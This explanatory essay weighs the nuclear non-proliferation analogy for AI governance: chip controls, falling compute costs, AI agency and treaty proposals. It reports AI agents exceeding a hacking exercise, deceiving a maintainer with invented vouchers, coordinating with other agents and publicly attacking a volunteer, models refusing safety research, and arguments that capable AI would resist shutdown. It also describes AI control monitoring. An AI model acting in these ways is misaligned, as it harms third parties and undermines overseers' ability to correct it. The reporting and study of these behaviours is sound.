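Data, training methods and finished AI models are easy to share. But chips are physical objects that regulators can count and owners can keep from other people, so Sastry and colleagues recommend them as a point of control. A large cluster of chips also uses so much power that it is difficult to hide. Sastry and colleagues compare turning raw materials into chips for training models with processing and enriching uranium ore. Both are slow and expensive. The comparison isn't exact, because a chip does the processing and isn't used up by it, which makes it more like a centrifuge than like uranium.

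The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells those machines. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory from a handful of suppliers. At its narrowest points, this supply chain is more concentrated than the supply of any of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters watch because those goods could help make bombs. Sastry and colleagues note that each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

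Chip control can also tolerate more leakage than control of bomb material. Eight kilograms of stolen plutonium could become a bomb. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The theft of a few chips therefore makes almost no difference to who can train one.

The barrier is already keeping some countries behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei runs a large data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own chips, with about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

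### What the critics say

Klyman and Piliero accept the comparison up to a point, since a bomb and a large model both need a scarce physical input. But they argue that nuclear inspectors can check whether a country has moved from civilian to military use, while AI inspectors can't. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. A model's peaceful uses can't be separated from its dangerous ones in this way, because a model that helps chemists find drugs may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

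This difference is real, but the line between civilian and military nuclear material is less sharp than it sounds. Enriching uranium for power stations takes most of the effort needed to enrich it for a bomb, and Japan separates plutonium for civilian use. The IAEA therefore counts material instead of trying to guess a government's intentions. Regulators could likewise measure the compute used in a training run, but they would still need to know how much is dangerous, and nobody has found an AI equivalent of the critical mass.

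Horowitz and Kahn (2025) go further in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They say chips don't meet that standard because smugglers already get them into China and China has a strong incentive to learn to make its own. They expect the present dominance of a few firms to be temporary.

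They also point out that AI is useful at every level of ability, while a country with half the uranium it needs for a bomb has no bomb. A developer with half the chips it wants can still build a somewhat weaker model. Chip controls can therefore do some good even if some chips get through, but they are less likely than uranium controls to stop anyone completely.

Their argument is stronger against the hope of permanent control than against using chips to gain time, since they accept that export controls give the country imposing them a temporary lead. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. If that pattern holds, the barrier against other countries could last into the 2030s.

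### Cheaper to use and cheaper to train

Chips could stop being a barrier, even if they stay scarce, once people need fewer of them. Two kinds of cost that people often confuse are falling very fast.

The first is the cost of using a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well at 0.04 cents a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches a score, and about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early drop comes from competition, because a company can charge extra while it is the only one selling that level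 of ability.

These are prices for running an already trained model. They show how cheaply people could use a dangerous model once they had it, but not whether a small group could train one.

For training, the relevant figure is how fast better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold a year, from cases that ranged from twofold to 400-fold, but describes its method as quite unreliable. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so all of these estimates rely on a few models and a lot of guesswork.

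Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips when a frontier developer first trains it. If each trend continued, and chips themselves got no faster, this is how long it would take before fewer chips could do the same job in the same time:

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
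| 10 | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50 | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

The switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity needed to enrich uranium about 50-fold over several decades. If AI training became ten times more efficient each year, it would improve that much in about 20 months.

Small groups may not benefit as much as the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many of the gains depend on the size of the training run. In a tiny run, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older kind of network. In a run 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. At a scale closer to real models, the advantage might exceed 20,000 times, but Epoch AI warns that this figure extends the trend far beyond the experiments. If the pattern holds, much of the measured progress comes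 from developers training ever larger models, and someone with 100 chips is closer to the table's first row than to its third.

The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A chip barrier could keep small groups away from the newest models for a long time and still fail to keep them from reaching some fixed level of ability. If that level is already enough to cause a catastrophe, keeping them away from the newest models doesn't remove the danger.

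### Copying what others have trained

Developers can avoid repeating a whole training run through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute used to train the original. That saving is about as large as a year and a half of progress at tenfold a year. The two shouldn't be multiplied, because DistilBERT was a small model from 2019 and the tenfold estimate may already reflect some distillation. But a distiller needs only enough of the stronger model's answers, not a copy of the model, and companies sell those answers to the public.

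Copying the model itself saves even more. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole a warhead, by contrast, would have only one, and its owner would notice it was missing. Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies of a model on different chips, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

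A copied model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train, and Barnett says a few may be enough. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that by late 2025, the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. These are smaller models rather than copies of the leading ones, but they show how little hardware people need to run something close to the previous year's best. Sastry and colleagues therefore regard the release of weights as a serious threat to chip controls.

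### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips are easier to smuggle than plutonium because they give off no radiation for port detectors to find and look like ordinary electronics. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be 100,000 chips, which matches Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. They probably went to many buyers over a long period, so they may not all be in one place. But a nuclear inspector would consider it a disaster if a comparable share of the material a bomb programme needs went missing.

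Distance also matters less for chips than for bomb material. A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in another country, without importing any, whereas a state can't enrich uranium remotely. The United States tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits (BIS, 2026).

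The rule requires anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold in a technical unit equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by splitting its work between them. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries where the government fears chips will be diverted, with an exception for many American companies.

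The United States has both loosened and tightened its export controls on AI. In January 2026 the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began to consider applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. In May it tightened its control of chips by confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too (CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). The November rule then removed the export category created in January 2025 for model weights, the part of an AI system that is easiest to copy. Officials had already said they would not enforce that control.

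### How long could a chip barrier last?

A shortage of chips would probably keep a group with about 100 of them from training a model of a given ability for three to ten years after a frontier developer first trains one. This assumes that the weights stay secret and that nobody distils the model. If the weights get out, anyone who can afford a few chips can run the model without having to train one. A developer might also publish an equally capable open-weight model within a year, as developers have been doing.

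The scarcity of fissile material has kept the bomb from terrorists for 81 years, and no known trend threatens to end that soon. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may delay people from getting a capability rather than prevent it, and that society would have to use the delay to prepare. A delay of a few years is much shorter, but it could still be valuable. Three years would be long enough to repair a lot of software or stockpile vaccines, if governments started at once.

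Optimists can fairly say that chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. About 15 countries mine uranium, but only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If the suppliers acted together, they could leave a developer well behind the frontier fairly quickly. Nobody has ever had such power over a state with its own uranium and a working enrichment plant.

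Pessimists can reply that these advantages apply only before training ends. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to find every copy and watch much smaller clusters of chips. This resembles the problem in Bostrom's story, with a downloaded file and a few powerful processors in place of the glass and the battery.

Export rules also cover only part of what pessimists fear. The IAEA inspects a country's own civilian plants to check that its government isn't diverting the material. The American chip rules keep compute from foreign companies, mostly Chinese ones, but don't limit what American developers train at home, where most of the world's AI compute is. They wouldn't prevent an accident at an American company. The nuclear barrier had the same gap, since it kept plutonium from Aum Shinrikyo but not from the two governments that came closest to using it.

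## Does it matter that bombs do not act on their own?

A nuclear bomb does nothing until a person decides to use it. Pessimists say advanced AI would be different because it could make such decisions itself. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Soares told the podcast host Jim Rutt that a nuclear weapon has no goals of its own and never tries to escape containment or make itself more explosive. He expects AI much smarter than people to have goals that nobody gave it and to be able to invent its own weapons.

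The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar comparison in his book *Nexus* (2024). He says that bombs don't choose whom to kill, but an AI can take in information and reach a decision without a person, so he calls it an agent rather than a tool. Harari's version assumes less than Soares's, because a program that turns down loan applications already makes decisions in this sense, even if it has no hidden aims and nobody fears it will escape.

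### Why it helped that bombs have no plans

There were about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. If each had kept looking for a way to detonate, learned from failed attempts and behaved well during inspections, humanity would probably not have survived long. The warheads' lack of goals therefore helped people survive, in a way that their being made of metal rather than ceramic did not.

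Nuclear weapons did not act on their own, so people had to order an attack and carry it out. Those people could expect to die in the war, along with their families, so rivals could deter them. Colleagues could persuade them not to attack, as Arkhipov did with Savitsky on the submarine B-59. They could also be removed from their posts. Truman dismissed MacArthur, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964, partly because of the risks he had taken over Cuba.

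A capable but misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, would be an additional decision-maker, and a harder one to deal with. It can't die the way a general can, because a copy may be running elsewhere. Arguing with it might change its beliefs about how to reach its goal without changing the goal. Replacing it means switching it off or retraining it, and Soares thinks a smart enough AI would resist both. It would have reason to do so even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off and won't pursue that goal once it is given a new one.

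Fear isn't always a safeguard, though. Savitsky's fear made him more dangerous, and a machine in his place would not have panicked. An AI with goals can also be deterred, since it has a reason to behave if it expects people to catch it and shut it down. But this works only while the AI thinks it would lose. For four decades, Washington and Moscow each thought they would lose a nuclear war, but neither was steadily getting smarter than the other, as an AI might get smarter than people.

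### Goals, capability and opportunity

Soares's version needs three premises:

1. Goals: some advanced AI persistently pursues outcomes that its developers did not intend.
2. Capability: it can get past the people and systems that would stop it.
3. Opportunity: it has enough access to the world to act before anyone corrects it.

A goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning, because it searches for another way to win whenever its opponent blocks one.

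If each of the three premises has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. But companies tend to give more capable systems more access, so the premises are probably not independent. If a capable AI has a 90% chance of getting the access it needs, the chance that all three are true rises to 22.5%.

Most of the argument is about goals. Soares told Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that developers grow AI rather than craft it. They write a program that adjusts a huge number of internal numbers until the model does well on its training data, but nobody decides what each number is for. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI's engineers had no line of code to delete. They instructed it to stop, which Soares says largely didn't work.

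Soares compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet and fatty food, and at the time this taste kept them healthy. Once their descendants could make foods like Oreos, the same taste made them ill. An AI's aims may likewise match its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once it is powerful enough to have more options. On this view, the good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence that their aims are right, since an AI whose aims merely overlapped with the right ones would also behave well in training. He therefore looks at odd cases, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they can say, when asked, that nobody should do this.

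If Soares takes misbehaviour as evidence of unwanted drives, he must also take a fall in misbehaviour as some evidence against them. He can reply that stronger systems may hide their drives. That is possible, but the more he relies on this reply, the harder it is to see what could prove him wrong.

### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence so far comes from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents in July 2026, described in its *Incident Report*. The exercise used a simulated network, but the agents also had access to the real internet. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports for that model.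 In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the agents did not escape. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But some agents went beyond the task even with correct instructions, and nobody had told any of them to deceive people.

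Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and has worked on AI since the 1970s, gives a sceptical reading of an earlier incident in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Kaplan points out that OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks. Once out, it finished its assigned task and reported the results. He concludes that computers have no goals apart from their instructions, and that if somebody orders an AI to wipe out humanity, the fault lies with that person. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise objects to the word "rogue" because it unhelpfully treats software like a person.

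Kaplan is right that the model showed no sign of wanting a life of its own, and a system whose aims end with its task is much safer than one with lasting ambitions. But he also says that an AI which departs from its user's intentions has a "bug", and pessimists could accept that word, because they fear a system that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody approved. It would have made little difference to the maintainer who received the malicious code whether the agent behind it had ambitions. Kaplan had not changed his mind by October, when he told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of AI rising up against humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense". He did compare chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and said that agents were a more serious matter.

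Another excuse for the agents is that they thought they were playing a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models gave similar results. So the excuse explains at most part of the behaviour, although UK AISI couldn't establish how far the original agents understood that their actions were real.

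Incidents this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records of its models' work that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. In those four, a test built by an outside partner was mistakenly connected to the internet, though the models had been told it was not. Anthropic also describes an incident outside testing, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

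In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for about 11 days, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An optimist can take this as a sign that control works, since the company noticed the problem, stopped, and changed its procedures before starting again. It could stop because people were still in control. The pause was also a real sacrifice, because OpenAI lost time in a race with its rivals.

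These cases most strongly support the opportunity premise. Testers gave the agents internet access, on purpose or by accident, and at AISI the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone noticed. The cases also support the weaker form of the goals premise, in which an agent chooses harmful means to a given end. They give much less support to the claim that agents have lasting aims nobody assigned. The capability premise did not hold for these systems, because a careful volunteer could stop one of them and the institute shut down every run within an hour of its first alert. That may change soon, as Franzen reports that Dario Amodei warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months.

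### Machines and routines in the nuclear system

Warheads never act on their own, but this is less true of the systems around them. In 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD sent bomber crews to their aircraft. The Soviet Union went further in 1985, when it put into service a system called Perimeter that leaders could switch on in a crisis. Once on, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

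The American journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Most of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from a few former insiders, so these details are less certain than those of the American false alarms.

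Organisations also did things that nobody had chosen. On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, the US Air Force launched a long-range test missile from California because the test was on the schedule. The next day an American spy plane on a routine flight near the North Pole got lost and strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. No leader had decided that nuclear-armed aircraft should meet Soviet ones, but the American fighters carried nuclear missiles because the crisis alert had changed what ground crews loaded.

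An optimist would be partly right to say that humanity has therefore already dealt with systems that act without anyone's decision. But neither the chip nor the flight schedule looked for ways around the people trying to fix it.

Military organisations are a closer match for AI than bombs are, because they pursue goals, resist correction and, as Sagan argued, sometimes hide their accidents. But they consist of people, some of whom leak secrets, refuse orders or retire, and all of whom would have died in the war they risked.

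### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention, which could be a bluff. Each then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally being more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

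In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule turned two lesser moves by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The table covers 14 appearances per model, counting each model's game against itself as two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening all-out war | Reached all-out war |
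|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games might have called it the safe model. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

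The rules of the game encouraged the nuclear use behind the famous 95% figure. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders the models played had a high tolerance for risk. No people played the game, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. But Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

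Payne suggests that the models may have used the weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. If so, the result supports the pessimists' point about agency. He also suggests that the human norm against nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, because the only crises between great powers on record are ones in which it held. This second explanation would instead support the reply about luck.

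The war scholar Peter Singer answers this kind of research in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He thinks no government will let an AI decide on a nuclear launch. An enemy could feed it false data, and there has been no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides for it to learn from. Politicians rarely doubt their own judgment enough to hand over their most important decision, and dictators are even less willing to share power. Armed forces also don't seem to want such a system. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Armies want AI to find moving targets, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

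Singer worries that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war. It intensifies arms races and helps deceive leaders. It also guides new missiles that manoeuvre around radar, which could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

The history of Perimeter partly supports Singer, since even the Soviet leadership kept officers in the bunker. But the Soviets built it because they feared dying before they could give an order, and the shorter warning times that Singer describes would strengthen that fear. Some government may then want a Perimeter with fewer officers. Singer's argument also does not answer Soares's, because politicians' reluctance to hand over power is no protection against an AI that acts without their permission.

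### Orders that an AI might refuse

A bomb works equally well for anyone who can set it off. An AI could have values that make it refuse to help a terrorist design a weapon or a general plan a coup. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their worst orders, and some have refused. If machines replace soldiers and officials, that check disappears unless the machines can refuse too. For someone like Franzen, who mainly fears people using AI to hurt other people, an AI with some conscience is safer than one that always obeys.

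But the ability to refuse harmful orders also lets an AI refuse useful ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in safety-relevant research. Open refusal is far better than secret sabotage, because people can give the work to someone else. But pessimists care most about the order to shut down, which they want an AI never to refuse.

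Developers could try to build an AI that declines to do harm but never resists correction, much as a conscientious officer might refuse an order and accept dismissal for it. No one yet knows whether an AI can be reliably trained to behave this way, and Soares counts this among the unsolved parts of alignment. Nuclear engineers never faced this problem because bombs don't make decisions.

### AI systems that check each other

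Optimists also expect well-behaved AI systems to guard against hostile ones. Kaplan proposes "benevolent AI", supported by regulation, as protection against malevolent AI. This defence has no good nuclear equivalent, since a second bomb can't stop the first from exploding. AI systems already do some of this monitoring. For example, Claude searched Anthropic's records for dangerous behaviour by other copies of Claude.

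Friendly AI systems can be very likely to outnumber hostile ones. If there are ten equally powerful systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being hostile, there is a 65% chance that at least one is hostile but only about a 1 in 600 chance that half or more are.

The result depends on both assumptions. If each system has a 50% chance of being hostile, there is a 62% chance that at least half of them are. If all ten share any flaw that one of them has, there is a 10% chance that all of them are hostile. A one-in-five chance of such shared flaws raises the chance that at least half are hostile from about 0.2% to about 2%. Developers use similar methods and train on much the same text, so the chance of shared flaws seems higher than one in five.

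Pessimists object that the plan assumes alignment succeeds, since nobody can make the guards without knowing how to give an AI the intended aims. Agents might also cooperate instead of checking each other. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

This objection is strong against relying on guards alone, but weaker against using them as one precaution among several. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, looked for ways to get safe work from a strong model that might be hostile. In one method, a weaker, trusted model checked the strong model's code, and people inspected the most suspicious parts. The guard doesn't need perfect values or as much ability as the system it watches. But the wider the gap in ability,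 the more likely the guard is to miss something, so the method gives people time to work on alignment but can't replace that work.

### Is this the most important difference?

Agency matters when an AI's decisions serve lasting aims that nobody intended and the AI is capable enough to defend those aims. Pessimists therefore need to show more than that AI can make decisions, since even a thermostat does that in a trivial sense. If both conditions become true of advanced AI, this difference from bombs matters more than the others. Limiting the number of developers and the supply of chips keeps dangerous tools away from dangerous people, but it does little about a danger that starts inside the most careful developer's own data centre. Deterrence and treaties would also be much less effective, because they work by giving people reasons to hold back.

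Nuclear history offers the least guidance on this difference, because warheads have no goals for historians to study. The case has to rest on evidence about AI, and in 2026 that evidence shows agents choosing harmful ways to complete assigned tasks, and people stopping them. Kaplan would have much more trouble explaining an agent that finished its task and then kept working towards an aim of its own. No agent did that in the AISI or Hugging Face incidents.

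## Can pessimists reject this precedent and still draw on nuclear history?

Early in his conversation with Rutt, Soares said AI differs from nuclear weapons because a bomb has no goals. Towards the end, he argued for restricting the training of powerful AI much as governments restrict uranium enrichment, and cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA in support. An optimist could fairly ask why he treats nuclear history as evidence for a treaty but not as a reason to expect that humanity will survive AI.

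Other pessimists also draw on nuclear history. They cite the Cold War when they predict that AI developers will race each other. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international agency for AI along the lines of the IAEA. Later that month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Written out, the charge of inconsistency is:

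1. Pessimists say that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for survival of the bomb to be reassuring.
2. They also draw conclusions about AI from nuclear arms races, inspections and treaties.
3. If the differences defeat the first inference, they defeat the others too.
4. So pessimists should give up either their reply to the reassurance or their own use of nuclear history.

Line 3 is the weak one, because different inferences depend on different features of the nuclear case. The signatories of the 2023 statement were comparing how much attention several dangers deserve. That comparison requires both AI and nuclear war to be capable of enormous harm, but it doesn't depend on how the Cold War went. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the comparison misleadingly simple and warned that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race. That is a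 reason to be careful with the statement, but it doesn't make the signatories inconsistent. A prediction that AI labs will race is more open to challenge, because it assumes that the labs have the same motives as the nuclear powers.

### The same charge against optimists

An optimist would be equally inconsistent if they called the nuclear comparison absurd when it was alarming and then relied on it for comfort. It is harder to show that a particular person has done both.

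At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the comparison "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", according to NDTV. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips. He was also arguing about exports, not about whether humanity will survive AI, so his objection is only half of the charge against pessimists.

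Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and one of AI's best-known enthusiasts, comes closer to arguing that AI is safe because humanity survived the bomb, but he doesn't make that argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John von Neumann wanted to start World War III* (2023), he said that nuclear weapons had prevented another world war, and that senior scientists have a terrible record of making moral judgments about their own inventions. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he describes AI as code and likens today's worries about it to the nuclear debates. He is comparing the debates, so his comparison doesn't require AI to resemble a warhead.

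Pessimists should be more troubled by his example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought a third world war was inevitable and apparently wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. He would have started a war to prevent one that never came. People who are equally certain that AI will be catastrophic could justify almost any measure to stop it.

In *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, Andreessen's colleague Torenberg (2026) uses the nuclear comparison against Amodei. He imagines that a private company invented the bomb in 1945 and offered Truman a version that disabled itself over cities, but kept unrestricted bombs for itself. Truman would hardly have accepted this. Torenberg concludes that people who think AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon can't treat it as ordinary private property, as he thinks Anthropic did when it resisted giving the American government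 the access it wanted.

Amodei can answer that his remark at Davos was about keeping a scarce input from a rival, which doesn't settle who should control the finished product. But if a model were as destructive as a warhead, a company that wanted sole control of it would need a strong justification. Torenberg, though an AI investor, says that 80 years without destruction don't show that AI will go the same way, or even that humanity has succeeded with nuclear weapons.

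The charge of inconsistency fits Soares better than any of these optimists, since he both drew on the nuclear comparison and rejected it in one conversation. Whether he was inconsistent depends on what he was trying to prove with it.

### A treaty modelled on enrichment

Soares wants a treaty under which an international body would monitor specialised AI chips and make sure that nobody uses them for new, larger training runs. Anyone could keep up to about eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place without monitoring. Developers could keep running existing models, though governments might agree to go back to smaller ones, as the naval powers scrapped warships under treaties after the First World War. The treaty would also ban much of the research on making AI smarter than people.

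Rutt objected that this sounded like tyranny. Soares replied that people can't enrich uranium or build a reactor in the basement either, and nobody thinks the IAEA oppresses them, because hardly anyone wants to do those things. The eight-chip limit would likewise not affect most people, since that many chips cost well over $100,000.

This is a fair use of nuclear history. Rutt had suggested that such controls would be intolerable in a free country, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a free country can tolerate strict controls on a dangerous technology. Similarly, the INF Treaty refutes the claim that hostile powers can never agree to destroy weapons they value, though it doesn't show that they usually will.

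Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such agreements are impossible, and that if they are possible, each attempt has a 20% chance of success. Their forecast for the next attempt is 10%. One successful treaty would rule out the first possibility and double the forecast to 20%, but the next attempt would still probably fail.

Optimists can make the same limited claim about survival. Survival refutes the view that a species able to destroy its civilisation must do so within a few decades, but it does not show how likely survival was.

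Rutt's main objection was that competition between companies and between states made the treaty exceedingly unlikely. He also thought that campaigning for it would take attention from nearer dangers, such as people using weaker AI to make a pathogen. Instead, he proposed a "priesthood" with the codes to cut off power to data centres. Soares thought this even less likely to work. He drew hope from the present situation, in which leaders who could stop the race do not yet understand the danger.

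Nuclear history partly supports that hope, but the NPT came only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, according to a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues. If those conditions were necessary, what Soares hopes for may have to wait until Washington and Beijing are more afraid of AI than of each other.

The comparison with uranium enrichment is weakest for the research ban. A bomb still takes kilograms of uranium or plutonium, but the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling, so the eight-chip limit would have to fall too unless people stopped finding better training methods. Soares therefore wants to ban some research into such methods. The nuclear powers kept secrets, but their limits on uranium never depended on stopping the world's physicists from doing research.

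Soares cited as a precedent Szilard, who persuaded Fermi and others to withhold results that might have helped Hitler get the bomb. Szilard's campaign shows that scientists can agree to keep quiet, but it is doubtful that their silence slowed Germany down. In a popular account, it led German scientists to reject graphite for their reactors and rely on heavy water, which was much harder to get. But in 1989 the historian Mark Walker, working from German records, found that a German physicist had realised that impure graphite had spoiled the early tests, and had told the army how to purify it. Officials chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons.

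### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a broader defence of such comparisons, reviews how scholars use them. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, and followed up the reference lists. She kept the 43 works that mainly concerned AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or institutions, examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and made recommendations.

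She sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. The last group concerns nuclear power more than nuclear weapons. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear plant operators do. A regulator could adopt this rule whether or not surviving the Cold War is a reason to expect that we will survive advanced AI.

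Hatz argues that the analogy has several uses, such as supplying concepts, that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Stafford and colleagues combined the fear that drives arms races with features of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

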